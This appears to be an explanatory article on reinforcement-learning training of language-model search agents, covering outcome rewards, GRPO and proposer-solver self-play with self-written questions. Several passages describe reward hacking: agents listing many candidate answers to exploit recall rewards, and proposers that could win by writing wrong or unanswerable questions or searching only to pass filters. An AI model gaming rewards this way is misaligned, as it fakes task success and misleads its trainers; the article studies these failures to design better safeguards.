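# Search agents trained on questions they write themselves, and the reward hacking this invites

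## How a language model is trained to search

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by calling a search tool over several turns. An ordinary language model relies on what it learned in training, and when it knows little about a subject it often guesses confidently. A search agent can look something up, read the results and search again. Since early 2025, several research groups have trained such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question, a program checks the answer, and training makes the behaviour that led to correct answers more likely. This requires a large supply of questions with known answers. People originally wrote these questions, but in a newer line of work the model writes them itself.

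*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows what search adds with an example in which two models are asked for the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. The model without a search tool took the singer to be Beyoncé and answered Houston. The model with a search tool looked up the perfume, found Britney Spears, then looked her up and correctly answered McComb, Mississippi.

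### One question from start to finish

The perfume question is a multi-hop question, meaning that its answer requires combining facts from two or more documents. Another, clearer example from Jin and colleagues is a question about the location of the company that distributed "Revenge", a single by the rapper XXXTentacion.

The model first reasons that it needs the name of the distributor. It then writes a search query between two marker tags. The program that runs the model detects the closing tag, pauses generation, sends the query to the search engine and pastes the results into the text. One passage describes a mixtape called *Revenge*, released by Empire Distribution. The model resumes generating with that passage in its context and writes a second query, for Empire Distribution's location. The new passage gives the company's headquarters as San Francisco, California. The model copies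 that location between a pair of answer tags, and the attempt ends.

A rollout is one complete attempt, including the model's reasoning, tool calls and final output. Jin and colleagues allowed four actions per rollout and returned three passages per query. If the model wrote neither a query nor an answer, the program inserted a sentence prompting it to rethink.

In this rollout, the question is about a single, but the passage is about a mixtape of the same name, and the model never checked that the two had the same distributor. The rollout still earned full reward because its answer matched.

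### Rewarding only the final answer

An outcome reward depends only on whether the agent's final answer passes a check. Nobody grades the queries or the reasoning, and nobody has to write example searches for the agent to imitate, which would be expensive at scale.

Search-R1 is the standard version of this recipe. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a representative baseline and replicates its set-up. To train it, Jin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The training questions came from two existing collections, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Training ran for 500 steps and aimed to maximize the average reward minus a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model, measured as a KL divergence (a distance between two probability distributions). Jin and colleagues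 could start reinforcement learning directly from a base model, whereas many later systems first fine-tune the model on example searches. Over the first 100 steps, the model's responses got shorter as filler disappeared. After that, the reward and the number of searches per question both rose.

A rollout contains both tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model wrote and tokens that the search engine returned. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in a rollout according to its reward. If it were applied to all of them, it would train the model to produce Wikipedia passages. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) says this teaches the model to generate external content at the expense of learning when and how to search. To prevent this, a mask marks each token the model wrote with a 1 and each retrieved token with a 0, so that only the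 model's own tokens enter the loss. Jin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with and without the mask. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it.

Those seven benchmarks recur in nearly all the work on search agents, and an eighth has joined them more recently. The hop counts and test sizes below come from *MaskSearch* (Wu, Guan and colleagues, 2025).

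- Natural Questions (NQ): real queries that people typed into Google, mostly answerable from one Wikipedia page.
- TriviaQA: questions by trivia enthusiasts.
- PopQA: short factual questions about entities, many of them obscure.
- HotpotQA: 7,405 two-hop questions over Wikipedia articles.
- 2WikiMultiHopQA: 12,576 questions of two to four hops, also over Wikipedia.
- MuSiQue: 2,417 questions of two to four hops, which its makers composed by chaining single-hop questions.
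- Bamboogle: 125 two-hop questions, few enough that one question moves the score by 0.8 points.
- BrowseComp-Plus: much harder browsing questions, which the agent answers from a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web.

### Deciding whether an answer is right

The outcome reward needs a rule for comparing the model's answer with the answer recorded with the question. Jin and colleagues used exact match. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which both strings are put into a standard form, for instance by lowercasing them and removing punctuation, and the reward is 1 if the model's answer then equals any accepted answer and 0 otherwise. This check takes little compute, and a model can't earn the reward by wording a wrong answer persuasively.

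Exact match is also brittle. One question in *Search-R1* asks for the title of the debut album by the band Weezer, and the recorded answer is "The Blue Album". The model found a passage explaining that the album is self-titled and that people often call it "The Blue Album", and it answered "Weezer". That answer is defensible and arguably better, but exact match gives it no reward. *SanSi* (2026) measured how large this problem can get. After one form of training, a model's answers were about twice as long and its exact-match score fell from 32.5 to 9.6, but the share that a more lenient grader counted as correct hardly changed, going from 37.0% to 37.5%.

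The alternative is a judge, a second language model that reads the two answers and decides whether they mean the same thing. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge both to reward its agents and to evaluate them. A judge would probably accept "Weezer", but it requires an extra model call per rollout and can make mistakes that a string comparison cannot. Jin and colleagues avoided learned reward models partly to avoid the extra computation and partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward.

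That sensitivity leads to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Wu and colleagues encountered it with a reward based on recall, the share of the recorded answer's tokens that appear anywhere in the model's answer. Recall doesn't penalize extra words, so an agent that can't tell which of twenty cities is correct can list all twenty and get full marks. Wu and colleagues therefore tried a mild length penalty. It starts only when an answer is more than eight times as long as the recorded one, so eight one-word guesses at a one-word answer would still go unpenalized. It also never exceeds 0.8, so an answer that contains the right words keeps at least a fifth of the answer reward, however long it is. They also tried a judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) that marks each answer 0 or 1.

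*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same padding under a reward it calls exact match. A strict comparison of whole strings would give a padded answer no reward, so despite the name, the check presumably accepted any answer that contained the recorded one.

### From rewards to updates

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, uses the reward to update the model. It raises the probability of every token the model wrote in a rollout, in proportion to that rollout's reward. Implementations often subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that rollouts scoring below the baseline become less likely.

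The choice of baseline is where the later algorithms differ. PPO, which Jin and colleagues used by default, trains a second network to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, drops that network and takes the baseline from the model's other attempts at the same question. The program samples a group of rollouts, scores each one, and computes for each an advantage:

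advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Jin and colleagues sampled five rollouts per question in their GRPO runs. Suppose two of the five are correct, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.4) / 0.49, or about +1.22, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.4) / 0.49, or about −0.82. Training then makes every token the model wrote in the correct rollouts more likely and every token it wrote in the wrong ones less likely. This is a crude way to assign credit, because a sensible first query in a rollout that later failed gets the same −0.82 as the mistake that made it fail. Such errors average out only over many groups.

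| Correct out of five | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | no such rollout | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.49 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.49 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.40 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0 | no such rollout |

Some versions leave out the division. Lu and colleagues subtract only the mean, which in the two-out-of-five case gives +0.6 and −0.4.

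The top and bottom rows of the table, where all five rollouts are wrong or all five are right, matter most for the rest of the subject. In both cases every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Apart from the pull back towards the starting model, the group provides no training signal, although it took as much work to produce as any other. That work includes searches, and Sun and colleagues note that training may involve hundreds of thousands of search requests, which is expensive if they go to a commercial engine.

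How often this happens depends on how hard the question is for the current model. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the attempts are independent, five rollouts give a mixed group with probability 1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵. This is about 94% at p = 0.5, 41% at p = 0.9 or 0.1, and only 5% at p = 0.99 or 0.01. A question is therefore useful for only part of a training run. As the model improves, it starts to answer more questions correctly on every attempt, so a fixed set gradually has fewer useful questions left.

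### Where the questions come from

More questions would help, but good ones are hard to write. The writer of a two-hop question has to find documents that link up and make sure that only one answer fits. A wrong recorded answer harms training because correct rollouts get no reward, and if one rollout in five happens to repeat the mistake, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.00, the largest in the table. Lu and colleagues identify this dependence on carefully made questions and verified answers as the bottleneck in scaling up search-agent training.

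Offline question synthesis, used by WebSailor and ASearcher, is one response. In the general method Lu and colleagues describe, a pipeline starts from a known answer and a simple question that leads to it. It then replaces key details in the question one by one with more roundabout descriptions that the agent must resolve by searching. The earlier example could have been built this way. "Where is Empire Distribution based?" takes one lookup. Replacing the company's name with "the company that distributed XXXTentacion's single 'Revenge'" raises that to two, and replacing the rapper's name with a description of him raises it to three. The answer stays the same, and the designer sets the difficulty by choosing how many details to replace.

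Lu and colleagues see two limits. First, someone or something must still check each pair for correctness and consistency, because a vaguer description may fit more than one thing. For example, many companies have distributed a record called "Revenge". Second, an offline pipeline finishes before training starts, so it sets the difficulty of the questions without reference to the model that will attempt them, and can't adjust it as the model improves. A model that answers a question half the time in the first week may answer it 95% of the time by the third. By the arithmetic above, the share of useful groups from that question would then have dropped from 94% to about 23%.

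Lu and colleagues moved question writing into the training loop by giving one model two roles. As the proposer, it searches and writes questions, and as the solver, it tries to answer them.

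## How self-generated questions differ from self-play in games

A model that writes questions and then answers them resembles a program that learns a board game by playing against itself. Lu and colleagues call their method Search Self-play and trace the idea to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind. Self-play worked very well in Go, but several of the reasons it worked don't apply to questions.

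### AlphaGo Zero

Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from games between human players. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started from random moves and improved only by playing itself, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes the board position and outputs a probability for each move, along with an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and these usually lead to better move choices than the network would make alone. When the game ends, the program scores the board and records +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to the ones from the simulations, and its estimate of the winner closer to the real result. The improved network makes the next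 round of simulations stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Self-play in Go depended on fixed rules that decide who won. Silver and colleagues gave their program perfect knowledge of the rules. Human scoring systems are not well defined if a game stops before the players have resolved their borders, so during training the team used Tromp-Taylor scoring. It can be applied to any final position, so neither side could influence the count except by playing better.

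Both sides also play the same game. One network plays both black and white, so what it learns as one colour helps it as the other. Because the two sides are equally strong, each wins roughly half the time, and nobody has to adjust the difficulty to keep the opponent from being far too easy or far too hard.

Finally, a player learns more from a stronger opponent. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that the quality of the games rises as the player improves, so each new network learns from better play. To ensure this, Silver and colleagues had the new network play 400 games against the best one so far after every 1,000 training steps. It took over generating the training games only if it won more than 55% of these matches.

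They describe the method as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information, where whatever one side gains the other loses and both sides can see the whole position.

### One agent sets goals for another

Many tasks, such as stacking blocks with a robot arm, have no opponent. Asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues proposed in 2018, creates a contest between two agents by having one set goals that the other tries to reach. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021), Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train a simulated robot arm to move objects around on a table.

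The two agents, Alice and Bob, each get a copy of the same table. Alice moves the objects for a fixed number of steps, and the arrangement at the end becomes the goal. Bob starts from the original arrangement and tries to reproduce Alice's. Bob earns a reward for each object in the right place and a bonus for completing the arrangement. Alice earns 5 points if Bob fails and none if Bob succeeds, plus 1 point for setting a valid goal. As Bob improves, Alice has to find harder arrangements to keep earning the 5 points. Bob trained only on Alice's goals, yet it learned to do tasks the researchers had designed separately, such as setting a table and stacking blocks.

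Every goal Alice sets is possible, because Alice has just reached it with the same kind of arm from the same starting position. Alice's moves also serve as a worked solution, which Plappert and colleagues train Bob to imitate when Bob fails. They skip this when Bob succeeds, because Alice may have reached the goal by accident and in a roundabout way. Checking Bob's work is also simple, because the program measures how far each object is from its target position and rotation.

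A search agent's proposer has a job much like Alice's. But Alice proves that a goal is reachable by reaching it, while the proposer can write a question and an answer without proving that the answer is right.

### The proposer-solver loop

For a search agent, one pass through the loop goes as follows.

1. The training program gives the proposer a starting point, such as a passage of text or an answer.
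2. The proposer searches, reads the results and writes a question with a recorded answer.
3. A verifier, which is a model or a rule, decides whether the question is valid. The program discards invalid questions.
4. The solver attempts each remaining question several times, using its own searches. In these attempts it sees neither the recorded answer nor the documents that the proposer found.
5. A judge or a string comparison checks each attempt against the recorded answer. The share of attempts that match is the question's pass rate.
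6. The solver earns an outcome reward for each matching attempt. The proposer earns a difficulty reward, which is meant to favour questions that the solver finds hard but can solve.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both roles, and the loop starts again.

The goal is a self-generated curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that the model writes and adjusts to its current ability. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for easy questions, which pushes it towards harder ones.

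Lu and colleagues use different prompts to switch one model between roles, and they start the proposer from an answer in a prepared set. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) instead trains two separate models that begin as copies of the same one, and it uses no prepared questions or answers. It also has no separate verifier of the kind in step 3. It instructs the proposer to support its answer with passages and relies on the solver's pass rate to expose bad questions.

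The starting point matters more for self-generated questions than for Go, where every game begins from the same empty board and the players' moves create the variety. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several language models write 1,000 requests each and calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. With no starting material, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0, GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, and other models scored lower. When the prompts drew on a whole dataset of example instructions, the score rose to 29.1. These were general requests rather than search questions, but the results suggest that a proposer without starting material covers a fairly narrow range.

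### Absolute Zero and the Python interpreter

Researchers developed the loop on code and mathematics before applying it to search. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes and solves puzzles about short Python programs. As proposer, the model writes a program and an input for it. The Python interpreter then runs the program and records the output as the answer.

Suppose the program sorts a list of numbers and returns the second one, and the input is 5, 2, 9. The interpreter returns 5. The system can now ask three kinds of question:

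- **Deduction:** The solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output, 5.
- **Abduction:** The solver sees the program and the output and has to find an input. Any list whose second-smallest number is 5 will do, so the interpreter runs the program on the solver's list and checks that it returns 5.
- **Induction:** The solver sees several inputs with their outputs, plus a short description, and has to write the program. The interpreter tests the solver's program on other inputs that the solver hasn't seen.

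The interpreter also acts as the verifier. A proposed program must run without errors, avoid a list of unsafe packages and return the same output when run twice. Zhao and colleagues started the process with only one example, a program that returns its input, and they say the model could have started without it.

Even here, the checking has gaps. Two runs can't guarantee that a program always gives the same output. A program that returned a different value one time in a hundred would pass the check about 98% of the time. The description in an induction question is a larger gap, because the interpreter can check only the code. Many programs can fit the same few examples, so the description has to tell the solver which one to write, but Zhao and colleagues put no constraints on it. If the description is misleading, the solver may write a program that fits it and still fails the hidden tests.

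### Mathematics without an interpreter

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses one model for both roles, on what Yue and colleagues describe as simple maths and coding tasks. It samples several questions and then several answers to each. Yue and colleagues consider this too much computation for search agents, because each answer takes several rounds of searching.

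*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) took the loop further from anything a computer can check directly. It makes two independent models from a single base model, a Challenger that proposes questions and a Solver that answers them. The two train in turn, each staying fixed while the other trains (*Beyond Uncertainty*, 2026).

*Learning What to Practice* (2026) follows the same procedure. The Challenger writes a batch of questions, the Solver answers them, and GRPO uses those answers to update the Challenger. The updated Challenger then writes new questions, which are filtered to form the Solver's training set.

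A maths problem in ordinary language doesn't come with a program that computes its answer, so R-Zero has the Solver attempt the question several times and uses its most common answer as the label. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) points out that this label replaces the answer the Challenger proposed. The Challenger therefore can't cheat by recording a wrong answer.

The drawback is that the Solver's attempts are rewarded for agreeing with the majority, even when the majority is wrong. Suppose the Solver tends to make a particular mistake, and in training three of its five attempts repeat it while two get the right answer. GRPO gives each mistaken attempt an advantage of +0.82 and each correct one −1.22, so training makes the correct reasoning less likely.

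*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the answers from outside the model. Its proposer writes a question from a document that the solver can't see, which gives the proposer some evidence for its answer that doesn't depend on what the solver has already learned. Search agents extend the idea by having the proposer find its own documents and letting the solver search for the same ones.

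### Why factual questions have no interpreter

Marking an attempt means checking both whether the solver's answer matches the recorded answer and whether the recorded answer is right. For code, Python can do both, because the answer to "what does this program return?" is whatever Python returns when it runs the program.

A string comparison can do only the first check for the question "where is the company that distributed this single based?" The true answer depends on where the company's office is, which no program can calculate. A search engine can return passages about the company, but those may be out of date or describe something else with the same name. A model would still have to read them and decide what they imply.

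It is also hard to show that a question has only one answer. A single passage can show that an answer fits, but the verifier would have to rule out every alternative, including ones the proposer never came across, to show that no other answer fits. *Absolute Zero* mostly avoids this problem. A deterministic program has one output for each input, and where several inputs would work, the interpreter accepts any of them.

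Yu and colleagues surveyed studies of self-play in language models and found them concentrated in areas where a program can check the work, such as code and mathematics. They contrast these with tasks such as creative writing, where judging the result is subjective. Factual questions fall somewhere between. Their short answers are easy to compare with a recorded answer, but the comparison is reliable only if the recorded answer is correct. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards reduce incorrect and ambiguous answers but don't eliminate them.

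### What changes when one side writes the answer key

In Go, the rules fix how the score is counted, and neither player can change them. In the proposer-solver loop, the proposer usually writes or chooses both the task and the answer key, and it gets more reward when the solver does badly. Lu and colleagues supply the answer, but the proposer still has to write a question that fits it.

The easiest way for a proposer to win is to write a question that nobody could answer correctly, such as one about something that doesn't exist or one whose recorded answer is wrong. Lu and colleagues note that a proposer could keep the solver failing forever by writing incorrect questions. In Go, beating a strong player takes skill, so a win is good evidence that the winner played well. When a proposer beats the solver, the reward alone doesn't show whether the question was hard, ambiguous or wrong.

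So a stronger opponent no longer always makes for better training. A proposer can become very good at making the solver fail without becoming good at writing useful questions. Even if all its questions are valid, they can become so hard that the solver never succeeds, which leaves GRPO without a training signal. Self-play in Go stays balanced because both players are equally strong at the same task, but writing a question and answering it are different tasks, and a model can be much better at one than the other.

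The proposer and solver have some interests in common. Zhao et al. and Yue et al. both give the proposer no difficulty reward if every solver attempt fails, so the proposer benefits from making a question harder only as long as the solver still succeeds occasionally. Both roles also involve choosing search queries and reading the results, so when one model plays both, practice in one role could help in the other.

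The search engine is another difference from Go, and mostly an advantage. A Go player can in principle work out everything from the rules, but a factual question may depend on information that neither role has memorized. Two roles that start from the same model have the same gaps in their knowledge, and Lu and colleagues argue that earlier self-play methods were limited by what the model already knew. With a search engine, the proposer can write a question about a company the model has never encountered, and the solver then has a reason to look it up.

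However, both roles usually search the same collection of documents. If a page gives the wrong location for the company, the proposer will record that location as the correct answer, and a diligent solver will find the same page and agree. The solver then gets full reward, and their agreement seems to confirm the answer even though both relied on the same mistake.

### Whether Search Self-play is zero-sum

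Lu and colleagues write that their game can be regarded as zero-sum and adversarial. The rewards fit this description for any single question that enters training, because the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's average reward, so one role can gain only what the other loses. If the solver gets two out of five attempts right, it averages 0.4 and the proposer gets 0.6. If it gets four right, it averages 0.8 and the proposer gets 0.2.

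But the two rewards still add up to 1 when the recorded answer is wrong. The solver fails every time and learns nothing, the proposer gets the full reward, and the game remains zero-sum. Lu and colleagues therefore add a verification constraint, under which a question counts only if the solver can answer it correctly when given the documents that the proposer found.

With this constraint, the game as a whole is no longer zero-sum. If a question fails the check, it is left out of the contest and neither role earns anything from it. If it passes, the two roles split a total reward of 1. Both therefore do better when the proposer finds documents that support the answer and the solver reads them correctly. Lu and colleagues describe the constraint as adding cooperation to the competition. More accurately, the roles cooperate to get questions through the check, then compete for the reward on those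 that pass.

The cooperation between the proposer and solver is limited to filtering questions. Lu and colleagues first wrote it as a second objective, with the proposer trying to maximize the solver's accuracy when the solver had the documents. They found it inefficient to train on both objectives together, so they turned the cooperative one into a check on each question. The program discards questions that fail this check and continues until it has a full batch of valid ones. The updates use only the proposer's rollouts for accepted questions and the solver's ordinary search attempts, so the proposer isn't penalized for discarded questions and the solver isn't rewarded for correct answers during the check.

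The constraint also doesn't stop the proposer's reward from conflicting with the solver's learning. It tests whether the solver can answer a question when given the right documents, but the solver may still be unable to find them by itself. If a question passes this test and the solver then fails every search attempt, the proposer gets the maximum reward of 1 even though the solver learns nothing from the question.

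## How the proposer builds a question

The proposer can start from an answer, a document or a set of linked facts. If it starts from an answer, it can't invent a wrong one. A document gives it plenty to ask about, but it must also supply the answer.

### Starting from the answer

In Search Self-play, the proposer receives an answer and a number of searches, and has to write a question that takes that many searches to answer. The answers come from a fixed set of 50,000 that Lu and colleagues sampled at random from public training data, including the training sets of NQ and HotpotQA. About a quarter are people, and another eighth are times and dates. The proposer does not see the question that originally went with the answer.

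The prompt tells the proposer to work backwards from the answer. It should first think of something related to the answer, such as a person, place or event, and search for a fact that connects the two. It should then look for something that leads to that fact, and repeat this step until the chain has the requested number of links. The far end of the chain becomes the clue in the question. The question must have only one answer, give away none of the steps and be impossible to answer from general knowledge.

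One of the examples that Lu and colleagues print starts from the answer "Roger (alien)" and a request for one search.

1. The proposer searched for "Roger alien", although the prompt says not to begin by searching for the answer itself. One passage described Roger, a grey alien in the animated sitcom *American Dad!*, and the other two were about different Rogers.
2. It searched again with the sitcom's title added, and found more about the character.
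3. It picked out a detail from Roger's backstory, his crash at Roswell, New Mexico, in 1947. Its question asks which grey alien from *American Dad!* was involved in the Roswell incident.
4. The solver searched once, using almost the same words as the question. One of the passages mentioned the crash, and the solver answered "Roger".

The question meets the program's requirements, but it is easy. It names the sitcom, so a model that knows the show could answer from memory, which the prompt forbids. Grading the answer also requires a judge, because "Roger" is not an exact match for "Roger (alien)".

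In a longer example, the proposer was given "Castle Drogo" and asked to run three searches. It named Edwin Lutyens as the castle's architect and confirmed this with its first search. Its second search, on Lutyens's work with the garden designer Gertrude Jekyll, led to a garden at Hestercombe House, and its third found more detail about that garden. The finished question asks for a 20th-century castle in Devon designed by the architect who made the Hestercombe garden with Jekyll.

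The solver used only two searches, one for the architect and one for the castle, and one might have been enough. The passage about Castle Drogo describes it as the last castle built in England, located in Devon and dating to 1911–1930, so a search for 20th-century castles in Devon would probably have found it. The proposer built a chain, but its question described the end of the chain so precisely that the solver could have skipped the earlier steps.

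An answer alone also gives the proposer little context for writing a question. In *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduced Search Self-play and found that only 8.3% of the questions from early in training passed its validity check. They attribute the low rate to this lack of context.

### Starting from a document

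*Dr. Zero* works in the other direction. The program gives the proposer a Wikipedia passage and a number of hops. The proposer picks something the passage mentions, such as a person or an event, as hop 1. It then searches for a fact about hop 1 that isn't in the passage to get hop 2, and continues until it has the requested number of hops. The last hop is the recorded answer, and the question may not mention any hop except the first.

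The proposer doesn't need to search to write a one-hop question. In one example from Yue and colleagues, the passage covers the education of Robert Holmes à Court, and the question is which university awarded him a degree in agricultural science in 1962. The answer, Massey University, is in the passage. The solver can't see the passage, so it still has to search.

The prompt counts each item in the chain as a hop, rather than each step between items, so the questions sound longer than they are. A two-hop question names the first item and asks for the second, and a single lookup can connect them. The solver has to find an intermediate item only when the question has at least three hops.

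By default, Dr. Zero requests one-, two-, three- and four-hop questions in the ratio 4:3:2:1. Yue and colleagues say that 60% of the requests are for questions of two to four hops, but by the prompt's definition, only the 30% with three or four hops require an intermediate fact.

Yue and colleagues set a quota because proposers without one wrote mostly simple questions. They added search to two earlier methods, Self-Questioning Language Models and R-Zero, and had a Gemini model classify a sample of 500 questions. One-hop questions made up 93.4% of the first method's output and 95.6% of the second's. For Dr. Zero, they report the mix of questions they requested, but not a count of what the proposer wrote.

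They also trained solvers on three mixes. The table shows their average exact-match scores on the three single-hop benchmarks, the four multi-hop benchmarks, and all seven together.

| Mix of one- to four-hop questions | 3B single-hop | 3B multi-hop | 3B all | 7B single-hop | 7B multi-hop | 7B all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1:1 | 0.448 | 0.213 | 0.314 | 0.460 | 0.300 | 0.368 |
| 2:1:1:1 | 0.455 | 0.211 | 0.316 | 0.460 | 0.301 | 0.369 |
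| 4:3:2:1 | 0.467 | 0.220 | 0.326 | 0.477 | 0.293 | 0.372 |

The default mix has the best overall average for both models, but the 7-billion-parameter model's gain comes entirely from single-hop benchmarks, and its multi-hop average is slightly lower. The second and third mixes both contain 40% one-hop questions and differ only in that the default replaces half of the four-hop questions with two-hop ones. This change raised the smaller model's average from 0.316 to 0.326. These differences are small. In repeated experiments with the default mix, scores on individual benchmarks had standard deviations of up to 0.033, so the 7-billion-parameter model's overall range of 0.004 is weak evidence of which mix is best.

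The document matters much more than the mix. When Yue and colleagues removed it and trained the smaller model for one round, the average score fell from 0.304 to 0.245, the largest drop from removing any one part. The PopQA score fell from 0.392 to 0.239. They conclude that the proposer needs the document to write varied questions. This fits the low variety that Yu and colleagues measured in requests written without starting material.

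### Questions that only look multi-hop

A pseudo multi-hop question mentions several entities, but one document or one lookup is enough to answer it. *SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a proposer ends up writing one, even when prompted for a question that needs several documents.

In the first, the proposer stays close to the seed, the document it started from. It searches for surface facts about the same subject, then asks a question the seed alone can answer. Yue and colleagues give a two-hop example that fits this description. The seed was about carbon equivalent, a measure engineers use to predict whether a weld will crack. After one search, the proposer asked which formula based on the carbon equivalent determines whether a spot weld will fail, and recorded the answer as "The carbon equivalent formula". The question practically contains its own answer,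 and the search added almost nothing.

In the second, the proposer visits other documents but leaves the connections between them out of the question. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the proposer started with the answer "George Smith" and a request for three searches. The first search returned several men of that name, and the proposer chose a politician from Alberta. It then read about his trading store in the hamlet of Duhamel, the role of trading stores in general and the province's fur-trading towns, and concluded that Red Deer had been one of them. Its question was which politician set up a trading store that turned a small Alberta community into a fur-trading hub. The question doesn't mention Red Deer, and the article about Smith is enough to answer it.

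The solver made three searches, but they were all slightly reworded attempts to find the same article. The number of searches a question takes is therefore weak evidence that it is multi-hop, because the right page may just be hard to find.

To illustrate failures, Yue and colleagues chose a four-hop question with the same fault. The proposer made three searches and then asked when the Labor Party's branch in the Australian Capital Territory first sat as the territory's legislature. The question is badly worded, and answering it takes only one lookup, for the year the legislature first met.

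These failures are easy to miss because it is much easier for a program to count searches than to check whether a question depends on their results. Search Self-play rejects questions whose proposer never searched, and Dr. Zero gives the proposer some reward for making valid tool calls. A proposer can pass the filter and earn the reward by searching and then ignoring what it found. The solver then practices finding one page, but not using one page to find the next.

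### Writing down the chain first

Tan and colleagues address this by having the proposer write out an evidence chain before the question. The program gives the proposer a random document from a collection of about 15 million. The proposer picks an entity in the document, searches for a connected document, and adds a new entity or fact from that second document to the chain. It repeats this several times, then writes a question based on the whole chain. The prompt specifies that answering the question must require every link and that no single document may contain the answer.

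In the earlier music example, the chain would run from the single "Revenge" to Empire Distribution and then to San Francisco. The question "Where is the company that distributed 'Revenge' based?" uses both links, while "Where is Empire Distribution based?" uses only the second, even though the proposer has visited the same pages. Writing out the chain beside the question makes the unused link easy to see.

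Even so, the requirement is only an instruction in the prompt. Tan and colleagues filter the questions before the solver attempts them, and a verifier checks, among other things, that the chain is logically sound and that the proposer's search record supports the answer. No filter directly tests whether one document would be enough to answer the question. A reward based on how much searching the solver needed encourages the proposer to meet the requirement, but only indirectly.

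To test whether the chain helps, Tan and colleagues took 1,000 seed documents and generated ten questions per document with each of three setups. These were the untrained Qwen3.5-9B model with a naive prompt, the same untrained model with the chain prompt, and the model after SearchMaster training with the chain prompt. GLM-5, a different language model, then sorted each set of 10,000 questions into three categories. It labelled a question true multi-hop if answering it required evidence from several documents, pseudo multi-hop if a single lookup would do, and invalid if the question leaked its answer or the retrieved evidence didn't support it.

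| Proposer | True multi-hop | Pseudo multi-hop | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, naive prompt | 24.2% | 47.1% | 28.7% |
| Untrained, chain prompt | 45.6% | 38.6% | 15.8% |
| Trained, chain prompt | 78.6% | 15.0% | 6.4% |

With the naive prompt, pseudo multi-hop questions were the largest category and nearly twice as common as true ones. The chain prompt raised the share of true multi-hop questions by 21.4 percentage points, of which 12.9 came from fewer invalid questions and 8.5 from fewer pseudo ones. The instruction to build a chain therefore helped the untrained model support its answers more than it helped it avoid shortcuts. Training reduced shortcuts more than the prompt did, cutting the pseudo share by another 23.6 points.

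That last improvement can't be attributed to the chain alone, because SearchMaster training also rewards questions that need more searching and penalizes opening too many documents. The table has no row for a trained model with the naive prompt.

The labels also come from a model, GLM-5. It had no part in training, where a frozen copy of the starting model did the checking, so the proposer wasn't trained to satisfy the model that later graded it. But it is hard to establish that a question can be answered only by combining several documents. A model that reads a question and its evidence can't rule out that one of the other 15 million documents contains the whole answer. It might also be more likely to label a question multi-hop when the question comes with a neat chain. The gap between 24.2% and 78.6% is too wide for occasional mistakes to explain, but the exact shares are less certain.

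The better questions led to a better solver. On BrowseComp-Plus, the untrained model scored 30.12%. Self-play raised this to 45.18% with the naive prompt and 53.25% with the chain prompt. The naive prompt helped even though many of its questions were poor. The filters removed some of the bad ones before training, but the result suggests that practice on simple lookups still helps a model that searches badly.

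### Starting from a path of known facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between items, such as a link from a city to its country. Wu and colleagues (not the Wu of *MaskSearch*) use Wikidata, a free public knowledge graph, to lay out the chain before the proposer starts.

1. The program picks a random item in Wikidata and lists up to ten of its links, leaving out relations that are too general.
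2. DeepSeek-V3.2, an outside language model, chooses the link that continues the path most coherently, or stops if none is informative.
3. The program follows the link and repeats the process, keeping paths of three to seven links. The last item becomes the recorded answer.
4. It adds one to three side branches that leave the path partway along. These are plausible wrong turns, meant to make the question harder.
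5. The proposer receives the path, the branches and the answer, and uses them to write a question.

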